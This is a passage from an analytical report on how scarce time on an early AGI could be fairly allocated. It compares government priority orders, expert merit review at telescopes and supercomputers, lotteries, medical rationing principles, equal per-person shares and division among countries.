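Capacity is a harder problem, because Washington can't use any copy-hour that goes to Canberra. Wroe proposes that the United States build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries. An ally that provides land, power and chips could receive a guaranteed share of the resulting hours, and Americans would lose nothing as long as the chips were not already bound for the United States. Anthropic is considering a handful of countries, including Australia, as a second location for training data centres. Such exchanges would help poorer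 countries very little, since they have less to offer.

### Favourites and critics

A government that can move a company to the front of the queue can reward its friends. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) raised this concern in October about money spent under the Act, including support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow argues that administrations of both parties have used an ever-wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour.

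These complaints are about subsidies. A priority order is different because the government buys something and the supplier has to deliver it. But officials can justify both with the same vague phrase, "national defence". They could also favour a company more quietly with copy-hours than with money, since moving it up the queue doesn't require passing a budget.

Developers also favour some users over others. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers when they chose who would get their most powerful models. If the government stopped making the choice, it would return to companies with an interest in pleasing their largest buyers. Officials at least have a duty to consider a small water company that buys nothing from Anthropic.

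The government's power to punish is more worrying. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February, the president told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth said no military contractor could do any business with the company. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that blacklisting one company would show the others what the government was willing to do to them. A developer has strong reasons not to criticise officials who decide whether it can sell and which of its customers get a place on the list.

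The reply is that courts can stop abuses, and the Anthropic case partly supports this. On 26 March, within a month of the announcement, a federal judge temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's two designations and the president's directive. On 27 August the same judge struck down that designation, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's First and Fifth Amendment rights. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems, as Harris and Cho explain. The first ruling came fairly quickly, but Anthropic could afford the lawyers and knew what to challenge, whereas a small clinic left off a secret list would not.

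In November, Pentagon leaders discussed using the Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to a Washington Post report that cited three unnamed people. The Act gives officials no direct power to appoint a chief executive. But they could have used it to force Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would have cut its profits, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations never happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. Nvidia's board did reinstate Huang, but a person familiar with its thinking said the board had not seen the discussions as a threat.

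Even if the account is wrong, an official can use priority orders to bargain over something unrelated, because the orders affect profits. An early AGI would give officials more to bargain with, because an order would take research time from the developer as well as revenue.

### Rules that outsiders can read

The government has good reasons to keep some things secret. If it published the names of all the companies it protected, an attacker could target the others. If it explained a rejection in detail, the applicant might learn which threats the intelligence agencies knew about.

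Neither reason for secrecy applies to the criteria. For example, officials could publish a rule that infrastructure serving more people comes first, without naming the companies that met it. They could give rejected applicants a short reason and a right of appeal to someone with a security clearance. They could also publish how many copy-hours went to each type of use, and how many went to the government. If they refused an applicant because compute was short, they could say so, and the applicant would know to try again when more chips arrived.

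American officials write rules of this kind for other scarce goods. The Interior Department's rule on priority orders and allocation for energy, due for publication on 4 December 2026, sets out procedures for approving requests, policing compliance and hearing appeals. The department copied most of it from long-standing Energy Department regulations. The rule takes effect immediately, but the public has 60 days to comment.

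Nothing comparable exists for AI access. On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of the deadlines Reuters listed concerns who gets early access or how to appeal.

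Even a fair and public order of priority would not produce more computing hours. In October the administration said it would use the Act to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production. Tom Kloza, an energy adviser, told CBS News in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that American refineries had no spare capacity and would take months to bring units back into service. Data centres take at least as long to build. In the running example, if the government fills all 5 million hours on sale with DX orders, it protects the country from the threat it fears most at the time but leaves no hours for the drug company.

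## Having expert committees judge applications

Suppose the government's orders leave a million copy-hours a week for research, and 200 laboratories want them. An official can see that a power grid matters more than a tutoring firm, but probably can't judge whether an idea about tumour growth is any good, and other cancer researchers have a better chance. In a process called merit review, each applicant explains what it hopes to discover, and experts in the field rank the applications. Scientists already use merit review to share telescopes and supercomputers that no university could afford alone.

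Merit review would help small laboratories, which an auction puts at a disadvantage. Applicants don't have to pay, and reviewers have to keep applicants' ideas confidential.

### A supercomputer application

The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards 60 per cent of the available time on the department's largest supercomputers. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, and so can companies. The time is measured in node-hours, and a node-hour is one hour on one of the thousands of linked computers that make up each machine.

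A cancer laboratory that wanted a million node-hours for 2027 had to apply by 15 June 2026. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* allowed it 15 pages to explain what it would discover and why it needed such a large machine. It also had to supply a table of milestones with the node-hours for each, the lead researchers' CVs, and test results showing that its software ran well at that scale. A laboratory without test results could ask for a small start-up award to produce them.

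A panel of experts in the laboratory's discipline then judges the potential impact, which counts most. Staff at the computing centre check that the team is ready to use the machine, and an awards committee makes the final choice. The review takes four months, and the computing time becomes available in January, more than six months after the deadline.

For 2026, researchers submitted 143 proposals to INCITE requesting more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects received time, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge centre that helps run the programme. One award gave Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, about 1.2 million node-hours to study a protein on the surface of HIV. Just over half the proposals succeeded, but that rate overstates how easy it is to get time, because INCITE sends most small projects elsewhere and preparing a proposal probably discourages many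 other applicants.

### A telescope application

Competition for the Hubble Space Telescope is tougher. Astronomers measure its time in orbits of the Earth, which take about 95 minutes each. Hamanowicz (2026), in *HST Cycle 34*, counted 780 observing proposals requesting 20,487 orbits in this year's round. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the telescope's science programme, planned to award up to 2,700, according to its *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34*.

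Peeples (2026), in *HST Cycle 34 Discussion Panelist Orientation*, explained the process to reviewers. A request for 20 orbits to study a planet's atmosphere would go through these steps:

1. The team submits its proposal by 16 April, leaving out its members' names.
2. In May, four or five reviewers grade the proposal on its impact within its specialty, its impact on the rest of astronomy, and whether it really needs Hubble.
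3. STScI averages the grades and drops the weaker proposals. Each panellist may suggest rescuing one, but these hardly ever win time.
4. In late June, the panel meets by video for four days, discusses the remaining proposals, grades them again and agrees on a ranking. Anyone with a directly competing proposal leaves the discussion.
5. Once the ranking is final, the panel learns who wrote the top proposals. It cannot move a team down, but it can warn the director that the team may lack the necessary skills.

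STScI announces the results in July, about three months after the deadline.

Astronomers spend about an hour deciding how to use each hour of Hubble's time. Panellists typically grade 25 to 40 proposals, at 30 to 45 minutes each, and then meet for four days. For the 94 people on the discussion panels, the grading and meetings together take roughly 3,400 to 5,100 hours, while the 2,700 orbits last about 4,300 hours.

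Demand for the newer James Webb Space Telescope shows how quickly a review committee's work can grow. The figures below come from STScI's *JWST Cycle 4 TAC Results*, *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) and news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*.

| Webb round | Proposals | Hours requested | Hours on offer | Hours requested per hour on offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cycle 4 | 2,377 | 75,138 | 8,500 | 9 |
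| Cycle 5 | 2,855 | 99,782 | 8,000 | 12 |
| Cycle 6 | 3,639 | 138,460 | 7,700 | 18 |

The James Webb Space Telescope needed 552 committee members to judge its Cycle 5 proposals alone. Its users' committee has already discussed how to handle more proposals (Cowing, 2026, *JWST Users Committee Meeting*).

An early AGI would need many more reviewers. A tenth of the capacity in the running example could support about 2,200 projects a year at 40,000 copy-hours each. If competition were as strong as at Hubble, applicants would submit about 16,000 proposals. Judging them would take about 3,700 reviewers, if each did as much work as a Hubble reviewer. Finding that many experts is possible but difficult. Applicants could also use an ordinary AI to write dozens of proposals each, so the rules would have to limit how many a laboratory can submit.

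Someone else would still have to make the largest choice, which is how much time each field gets. Each Hubble panel receives a number of orbits to award and ranks proposals within its own area of astronomy. Cancer researchers could rank cancer projects in the same way, but they have no special knowledge of how much time cancer research should get compared with tutoring. A school's application also shouldn't be judged by what the school would discover.

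### Reviewing whatever is scarce

Not every shared resource needs a committee to review applications. *FAIR-Compute* compares two British research facilities with different shortages. DiRAC, which serves physicists and astronomers, is short of computing time. Its reviewers judge each application's scientific merit separately from its need for computing, and successful applicants receive credits for processor hours that expire every quarter. If a small project uses less than half of its allocation, or a large one less than 80 per cent, DiRAC asks why.

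JASMIN, a computing facility for environmental scientists, runs out of storage before it runs out of processor time. It has 60 to 80 petabytes of storage and about 55,000 processor cores. Its operators therefore share processor time among groups of users with little formality, aiming mainly to stop any group from monopolising it, and let outsiders use the spare capacity.

Expiring credits would suit an early AGI, since nobody can save its copy-hours either. But they can also cause a rush to spend leftover credits, which Harvard's scheme avoided. One facility director told the *FAIR-Compute* team that how much science a project produces has little to do with how many units it receives. Reviewers should therefore ask what a project learned as well as how many hours it used.

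The scarce resource may also differ from one AGI project to another. If copies can suggest a thousand drug candidates in an afternoon but the laboratory can test only ten a week, the panel should review access to the laboratory. The copies could work under a light rule like JASMIN's, since cutting their time in half might not delay the drug at all. (How much extra computing helps with hard problems is a separate question.)

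### Do well-known names win?

Reviewers may favour people they have heard of. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that men did better than women in each of 11 consecutive rounds of Hubble proposals. The gap in any one round was small enough to be chance, but the pattern across all 11 was hard to dismiss. Success rates for the period were 23 per cent for men and 19 per cent for women, according to *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2019).

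In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute began hiding applicants' names from the reviewers of proposals to use the Hubble telescope. Women then had a slightly higher success rate than men (8.7 per cent against 8.0) for the first time in 18 years. *Recommended Actions for the American Astronomical Society* (2025) cites this change as evidence that hiding names makes review fairer. But one or two proposals could account for a gap that small, and men did better again in the next three rounds, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024).

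Hiding names may have helped newcomers more. *ESA Science Programme Missions* also relays a report that early-career scientists' success rate at Hubble rose from about 5 to about 30 per cent. At Webb, which also hides names, 46 per cent of the lead researchers who won time in Cycle 5 had never led a Webb programme before. But the telescope is only a few years old, so that share would be high even if names were shown.

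Other advantages may remain. In Cycle 5, Webb's panellists won time for 7 of the 28 proposals they had submitted that went to their own panels, but for only 18 of the 215 that went to other panels. If their true chance was the overall average of 9 per cent, they would get seven or more successes out of 28 in only about one round in a hundred. They couldn't vote on their own proposals, but they may have known what their colleagues liked. This is only one round, so it is worth checking whether the pattern appears in others.

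INCITE asks for CVs and past awards partly because it needs to know whether a team can run a difficult program on a huge machine. An early AGI could do much of that skilled work itself, so reviewers would have less reason to see applicants' names. Someone would still have to check who was asking for help with a virus, but separate security staff could do that without telling the panel.

### Disagreement, caution and lotteries

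Even with names removed, whether a proposal succeeds depends heavily on who reviews it. For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged. They concluded that success depended about half on the proposal and its author and half on luck in which reviewers it got. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 medical research applications. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer than ratings of two different ones. However, all 25 eventually won funding, and reviewers may be better at spotting very weak proposals.

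Panels also tend to be cautious. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to proposals at a medical school, creating 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. This matters for an early AGI because one reason to give scientists time on it is that it might do something nobody has managed before.

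In a partial lottery, reviewers accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest, because they can't separate the close cases. A rough calculation suggests that this lowers the quality of the accepted proposals very little. Suppose there is room for one proposal in ten, quality follows a bell curve, and reviewers' scores are half quality and half luck. The proposals with the top scores will be, on average, 1.24 standard deviations better than the mean (a perfect panel would manage 1.75). If the panel instead fills half the places from the top and the other half by lot from the next tenth of the ranking, the figure is 1.19. A lottery among all the applicants would reduce it to zero, so the panel is still worth having.

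Some research funders already use lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses one for its Explorer Grants, which pay for unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide only whether a proposal is eligible and plausible. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants, of whom 126 replied. Of these, 63 per cent supported the lottery for Explorer Grants, but only 40 per cent wanted one for other grants. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications. The Swiss National Science Foundation also lets its panels draw lots when they can't decide between two applications. These schemes show that many scientists will tolerate a lottery, but not yet whether it leads to better discoveries.

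Committees can replace some of their guesswork with small trial grants. A project of 40,000 copy-hours uses as much computing time as 100 trials of 400 copy-hours, and ten copies can finish each trial in less than two days. A panel that thinks an idea is strange can then look at a trial result before rejecting the idea. Trials will favour ideas that produce results quickly, so a few full awards should go to projects that can't.

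### Work that cannot wait for a panel

A hospital with a dangerous software flaw can't wait three months for a committee to rank its application. *FAIR-Compute* found that human review, more than hardware, kept British facilities from serving more users. Reviewing one round of allocations takes roughly 60 to 100 person-hours, and applicants get decisions months after a call opens. The project therefore recommends a faster route for smaller requests. CHEOPS, a European satellite that studies planets around other stars, already accepts some Webb and Hubble proposals in any month without review by its committee.

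Webb's panels approve time for some emergencies in advance. In Cycle 5 they approved 13.9 hours to observe an asteroid that threatens the Earth, if astronomers find one. A panel could similarly approve 5,000 copy-hours for a hospital network, to start as soon as its engineers confirm a serious flaw. The reviewers would have time to check the plan, and the hospital would not have to write an application during an attack.

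### The Seattle dialysis committee

Committees face a different problem when they have to choose between people. In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, devised a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, which let people with kidney failure have dialysis for years instead of a few times. Far more patients needed dialysis to survive than the city's new dialysis centre could treat. Doctors first ruled out anyone medically unsuitable, along with children and people over 45. A committee of seven, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader, then chose among the rest.

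The journalist Shana Alexander described their work in *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies* (Life magazine, 1962). Nobody had given the members rules for choosing. They considered a candidate's age, sex, marriage, children, income, education, job, emotional stability, past achievements and potential. In *Medical Advance and Legal Lag* (1968), the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier objected that the committee was judging people by its own middle-class values. They thought a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly before it.

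In October 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. Coverage began the following July and ended most of the rationing of dialysis, because hospitals could buy more machines. But when every chip is in use, public money can only move copy-hours from one user to another, so a committee for an early AGI might have to keep choosing until more chips arrive.

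Expert panels can compare two cancer projects without deciding which patients deserve to live, but they may face that question when families apply on behalf of individual patients. Suppose 30 families each ask for 5,000 copy-hours to search for a treatment for their child's rare disease, and there is only enough computing time for three searches. Reviewers can estimate which searches are likely to work. If ten look equally promising, only the children and their families differ, and the panel should stop ranking. It could then draw lots, which many people also consider the fairest way to choose between equal claims.

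### The Genesis Mission credits

A gift of computing time may soon raise some of these questions. National Compute, a new company that pools capacity from several providers, plans to give the Trump administration $100 million in computing credits for researchers in the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, relayed the story from Politico, which cited two unnamed people. The White House declined to comment.

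Large providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI companies, so the credits could help researchers who would otherwise get nothing. But the researchers would still need a deal with the developer to run an early AGI, as would a foundation that owns its own chips. At $50 per copy-hour, $100 million would buy 2 million copy-hours, enough for 50 projects of 40,000 copy-hours each. That is about 20 hours of the running example's capacity.

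Antena 3 does not mention any rule for dividing the credits. If the credits were for time on an early AGI and 250 laboratories applied, the Genesis Mission could give each of them a trial of 400 copy-hours, which would use 5 per cent of the total. A panel that didn't know the applicants' names could then compare the results. The remaining hours would be enough for 47 full projects, so the panel could choose the best 24 and draw lots among the next 46 for the other 23 places.

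National Compute also plans to give every public-sector user $100 in credits. At the same price, that buys each user two copy-hours, which is too little to justify having a panel decide who gets them.

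## Giving everyone a fair claim

When everyone gets the same credit, nobody has to show that their project is better than somebody else's. If an early AGI is going to change everyone's life, perhaps everyone should get some of its time on the same terms. That depends on what a developer owes people who have never bought anything from it. The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness helps answer this question.

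### Claims and lotteries

There can be many reasons to give a good to a particular person, but Broome calls a reason a claim only if it is a duty owed to that person. The fact that somebody else would benefit is a reason but not a claim. Needing something doesn't always create a claim either. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, imagines needing an onion for dinner. A neighbour you have helped may owe you one, but very few other people do. Similarly, an insurer that would pay $100 for a copy-hour has no claim to it until the developer agrees to sell.

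Broome says fairness means meeting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose a developer has promised 1,200 copy-hours to a hospital, 600 to a school and 200 to a laboratory, but a data centre fails and only 1,000 are available. If the promises are equally binding, the developer should give each recipient half the hours it promised. People with equal claims to the same thing should get equal amounts.

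Broome's fairness only compares people with one another, so a developer that gives nobody any time is perfectly fair. By this standard, Anthropic treated its customers fairly during the eighteen days in June when none of them could use Fable 5. Broome therefore adds a separate requirement that people should get what they have a claim to. *Fairness between competing claims* argues that separating this requirement from fairness causes problems. The dispute matters for an early AGI because equal shares of its time could be fair in Broome's sense but too small to be of any use.

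Some goods can't be divided. If the 30 families seeking a treatment for a child's rare disease have equal claims, and there is time for only three searches, giving each family a tenth of a search would probably help none of them. Broome recommends a lottery, in which each family has a one-in-ten chance. He considers this second best because 27 families with equal claims still get nothing. If one family's claim were twice as strong as the others', its chance should be twice as high. Critics object that the strength of claims is almost impossible to calculate. *Fairness as comparative desert* (Wu, 2022) also finds problems with the theory but defends the idea that fairness means meeting claims in proportion to their strength.

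### What a lottery costs

Someone who wanted only to maximise total benefit would hold a lottery only if the options were equally good. Suppose two families each want the same 5,000 copy-hours to search for a treatment. The first family's search has a 40 per cent chance of success and the second's has a 20 per cent chance. Always choosing the first gives 0.4 expected treatments, while tossing a coin gives 0.3, a quarter less. A lottery that makes the first family twice as likely to win as the second gives 0.33, a sixth less.

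Broome (1998) argues in *Kamm on fairness* that when you can save either five people or one, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but you should save the five anyway because the extra good outweighs the unfairness.

The strength of a claim also depends on what it is a claim to. Piller's example is a choice between a young patient and an old one. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patient's is stronger, but if they have a claim to medical attention, the two are equal. Tutoring raises the same question. A child who learns slowly may gain less from each lesson, so a rule that maximised total learning would give that child fewer lessons. If every child has a claim to be taught, the rule is unfair. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses a similar conflict in how Oregon's plan for rationing medical care treated disabilities.

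### A quantum computer in the Netherlands

In *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing*, Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop (2026) build on Broome's principle to design a procedure for sharing a scarce machine. They try it on a small quantum computer that SURF, a Dutch computing cooperative for education and research, was due to host in 2026.

The host first finds out which laws and contracts already determine who gets time. It then writes down its own values and looks for cases where they conflict. For example, SURF values both justice and autonomy. Justice seems to be a reason to share the machine with researchers around the world, but autonomy may be a reason to keep it for Europeans, so that Europe depends less on others. The host asks the people affected about these conflicts and turns their answers into an access policy. If some conflicts remain, it reconsiders its values and tries again.

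The law sets many of the rules in SURF's case. A European public-private partnership owns the computer and controls half its computing time. It gives researchers free time if they share their results openly, and it can sell up to 20 per cent of its half to buyers, who don't have to queue for peer review. SURF and its partners decide how to use the other half.

At a workshop in February 2025, many participants thought SURF should sell time on a quantum computer only as far as the money improved the machine or helped users who couldn't pay. Lane and colleagues compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Others wanted SURF to earn as much as possible while quantum computers were scarce. One suggestion was to give the newest equipment to leading researchers and open older versions to the public.

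A developer could go through the same steps with an early AGI. It would first meet its contracts and any rated orders from the government, then have to justify how it used the rest of the computing time. But Lane and colleagues let the host judge how strong each claim is, and the people it consults can only advise. That may be acceptable for a research cooperative, but a company could list beating its rivals among its values, follow every step, and still keep most of the hours for itself.

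### What doctors do with too few organs

Doctors have been rationing for longer, and usually with more at stake for each person. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, compare eight principles for allocating resources such as organs and vaccines. They call a principle insufficient if it omits something relevant, and flawed if it includes something irrelevant. A good system can include insufficient principles but not flawed ones.

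| Principle | Verdict for medicine | What it might favour in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Include | Random draws among students or families |
| First come, first served | Exclude | Whoever sends requests fastest |
| Sickest first | Exclude | A hospital under attack |
| Youngest first | Include | Tutoring and research on childhood cancer |
| Save the most lives | Include | Patching or cancer research, depending on the estimates |
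| Save the most years of life | Include | Research on diseases that kill people early |
| Future usefulness to others | Include in some public health emergencies | Safety research or next-model research |
| Reward for past contributions | Include only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | People whose work trained the model |

The first two principles, a lottery and a queue, are meant to treat people equally. A lottery is quick, hard to corrupt and requires little information about anyone. Persad and colleagues reject queues because well-off people hear about them sooner and can get there faster. A queue for an AGI would be worse, since a company could write a program to fill it within seconds of opening. A lottery would need a limit of one ticket per person to stop a company from entering many times.

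Treating the sickest first and treating the youngest first both aim to help the worst off. Persad and colleagues object to sickest first because it neglects people who are less ill now but will be just as ill later. Sickest first makes more sense when the shortage is about to end, and a shortage of copy-hours may end sooner than a shortage of livers. In that case, a hospital whose computers are under attack could go first, while one with an old but isolated system waits for more chips. Persad and colleagues warn, though, that even a temporary shortage doesn't guarantee anyone a second chance. Sickest first works less well for a patient with three months to live, because new research would probably come too late. Youngest first is meant for people who may die having had very little life, so it supports research on childhood cancer much better than it supports tutoring.

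The medical analogy is weakest on total benefit. A liver can save one patient, but a successful search for a drug can help everyone who ever gets the disease. Total benefit should therefore count for more in choosing research projects than in choosing transplant patients. Unfairness may still arise later, if only rich patients can afford the drug.

The reason to vaccinate vaccine workers first is their usefulness to others. In the 1940s, an expert committee gave penicillin to American soldiers before civilians, partly according to how quickly they would return to duty. OpenAI applies a milder version of this principle by giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its frontier models through 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*. Safety research and next-model research can be justified in the same way, and next-model research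 can also increase the supply of copies, whereas a transplant patient can't increase the supply of livers. But Persad and colleagues warn that people can abuse this principle by choosing whose work counts as useful, and a developer that favored these kinds of research would be choosing its own work.

The last principle rewards people for what they have already done. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a stake in AI companies, saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and on creative work by tens of millions of people, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. Persad and colleagues would reward people who are irreplaceable and made a serious sacrifice, such as past organ donors. Hardly any single author meets that standard, since the model would be about as good without her books. The model would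 not exist without all the authors together, but that is a better argument for giving the public a share than for serving writers first.

Doctors also have an easier comparison to make, because all their patients want health. The running example compares a child's lesson with a blackout, and neither has an obvious value in years of life. The medical principles therefore help more in choosing between two patients or two students than between medicine and teaching. Persad and colleagues rule out ability to pay for scarce life-saving treatment, but most uses of a copy-hour are far less urgent.

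### Altman's slice of GPT-7

In May 2024 Altman suggested replacing a universal basic income with "universal basic compute", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024). Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman had already tested cash in an experiment paying more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, TechSpot reported. He liked compute because people would own part of what AI produces.

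Sam Altman has returned several times to the idea of giving everyone a share of AI computing power. In *Three Observations*, his February 2025 essay, he was open to a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, though he thought making AI very cheap might also be enough. He later described dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, who could pool or sell their shares. He called this a "crazy idea", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*.

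OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a personal AGI for everyone went further. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that people should be able to use AI "as much as they need". NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* noted that they did not explain how to get there. An OpenAI policy paper from April was more modest. The Decoder reported that it put access to AI on a par with literacy or electricity. But Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains that taking part in the economy should depend on useful, affordable AI and not on "the most powerful models", so a person could have everything the paper recommends and never use an AGI.

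OpenAI's record on public access is mixed. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the Intelligence Age is a policymercial* points out that the company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that included a public computing cluster for researchers, start-ups and community groups. The governor vetoed the bill. It also contained safety rules, so OpenAI may not have objected to the cluster itself.

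### About one second a day

Litowitz and colleagues calculated how many tokens (word fragments, usually three or four characters of English) there could be for each person in the world in 2028. They divided the highest projection of American electricity use for AI that year, 326 terawatt-hours (326 trillion watt-hours), by 0.0005 watt-hours per token. That gives 6.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens a year, or about 225,000 per person per day. At three-quarters of a word per token, the daily share is equivalent to a novel.

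Some of their assumptions are generous and others are cautious. They assume all the electricity goes to running models, although they estimate that training uses 30 to 40 per cent of it. Subtracting that share lowers the figure to between 135,000 and 158,000 tokens. With the lowest projection of electricity use, it would start at about 114,000. But they leave out data centres outside the United States and assume no improvement in efficiency after 2024.

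The result is very different for the early AGI in the running example, which has 100,000 copies for 8 billion people. Each person gets 1.08 seconds of copy time a day, or about six and a half minutes a year. Epoch AI estimates that people think at a rate of 240,000 tokens in a working day, or about 8 tokens a second if the day is eight hours long. At that speed, everyone would get about 9 tokens a day, or roughly seven words.

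The gap between 225,000 and 9 has two causes. If each of the developer's 800,000 chips uses about a kilowatt, including cooling, together they use 7 terawatt-hours a year, about a forty-seventh of what Litowitz and colleagues assume. The early AGI also uses more than 500 times as much electricity per token. Altman's equal allotments could work with a model that uses little electricity per token and still be hopeless with one that uses a lot.

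Each person's share might have to be smaller than Sam Altman imagined. Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything* quotes him as saying that everybody would get a trillion tokens. At 225,000 tokens a day, one person would take about 12,000 years to receive that many.

### Making a small share useful

The obvious objection to equal shares of an early AGI's time is that each person would get about one second a day, which is too little to use. People could save their shares, but a developer can't store unused computing time, so it would have to promise them time later. Saving enough for one hour of a single copy's time would take about nine years.

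A lottery would give people computing time in more useful amounts than an equal split. If the developer put all its capacity into prizes of one copy-hour, 16.8 million people would win each week, and the average person would win about once every nine years. People would get no more time on average than under an equal split, but an hour is long enough to get help with a legal dispute or a difficult diagnosis. People rarely need help in the week they win, so winners should be able to swap with someone whose problem is more urgent.

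Pooling works better for large projects. A school of 1,000 pupils would have 18 minutes a day, and a city of a million people would have 300 copy-hours. A charity could run a 40,000-copy-hour research project with a year's shares from about 365,000 people. Patients with a rare disease could never find that many members, so they would have to depend on donations.

Universal shares could also make everyone worse off. If people spend their seconds on themselves, nobody patches the power grid or looks for a cure for cancer, since most of the benefit would go to others. If the developer first set aside half its capacity for work that benefits everyone, each person would lose only about half a second a day, worth $2.74 a year at $50 per copy-hour. Protecting the grid is probably worth much more than that to almost anyone who uses it. This choice resembles Broome's between the one and the five,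 except that here everyone gives up a little.

Letting people sell their shares would raise a different problem. A whole share is worth about $5.50 a year at the same price, and many people would rightly prefer the money. If everyone sold to the highest bidder, this would amount to an auction with the revenue split equally. Poor people would get something, which answers part of the complaint about auctions, but the tutoring firm with rich clients would still get the hours. Sending $5.50 to each of 8 billion people would also be expensive, especially for those without bank accounts.

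Banning sales wouldn't help someone who needs the $5.50 and can't use the second of computing time, though critics may worry that the poor will sell their access to a very important technology for almost nothing. More reasonable rules would stop people from selling next year's share before anyone knows what it will be worth, and limit how many shares one buyer can hold. Without that limit, a few companies could buy most of the capacity, even though OpenAI says it wants to share AI widely to keep power from concentrating.

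Cash would be a much larger gift, at least for some people. Sanders's bill would take half the stock of leading AI companies for a public fund worth about $7 trillion, and pay Americans an estimated $1,000 or more each a year. That would buy one person 20 copy-hours, over 180 times the universal share. Americans couldn't all do so at once, because they would need nearly eight times the developer's yearly capacity, but they could spend the money on something else. Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", according to Mint's *Safety net cue*, but neither plan gives anyone a share of an AI's time.

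The best reply to the problem of small shares is probably to guarantee everyone access to a model that uses less electricity. The electricity that gives each person 9 tokens a day from the early AGI would give them about 4,800 from the kind of model Litowitz and colleagues have in mind. That is some 3,600 words, enough for a homework question or help with a medical bill. This guarantee would take only about 2 per cent of the capacity that Litowitz and colleagues project for 2028. The early AGI could then be kept for work the other model can't do, under whatever rule is best for that work. This arrangement resembles the Dutch suggestion of opening older machines to the public.

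People could exchange each voucher for either a second of the AGI's time or thousands of tokens from the cheaper model, and they could pool their AGI seconds for a shared project. Most would presumably take the tokens. The guarantee should rise as cheaper models improve, or in a few years it will entitle people to something obsolete.

### Countries with no frontier model

Countries could make use of computing time that would be useless if split among individuals. If the developer divided its copies of the AGI among countries by population, Kenya, with roughly 55 million people, would get about 690 copies, equivalent to 2,900 full-time workers. The copies could patch its hospitals' software or study diseases common in East Africa, and Kenyans would decide which came first. Even if the developer shared only a tenth of its capacity this way, Kenya would have the equivalent of 290 workers.

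Dividing the copies equally among countries would treat people very unequally, though it would be simpler. Each of the United Nations' 193 members would get about 518 copies. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have one copy for every 20 people, and India would have one for every 2.8 million. If claims belong to people, as they do in Broome's account, dividing the copies by population is a much better starting point.

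The developer's home country is unlikely to agree. Under a division by population, the United States would get only about 4 per cent of the copies, and in 2026 it was reluctant to share even with its allies. OpenAI wrote in June that many countries should be able to "build, benefit, and hold power", but did not offer them any fixed share.

The European rules for SURF's computer show what governments have accepted so far. Researchers outside Europe can use the partnership's half in return for international cooperation, or when their use benefits the European Union. Workshop participants suggested inviting foreign proposals on problems that matter to the region, or choosing applicants whose results Europeans could reuse. These are good ways to persuade a host to share, but they make access depend on what foreigners can do for Europe, which leaves out people whose only claim is that they need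 help.

Computing time alone may not be enough, either. A ministry with 690 copies and nobody to check their work could waste most of them. OpenAI is backing a study by IMPA, a Brazilian mathematics institute, on what research institutions need to turn access to AI into scientific progress. The study will examine engineering support, training and local infrastructure, among other things, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*.

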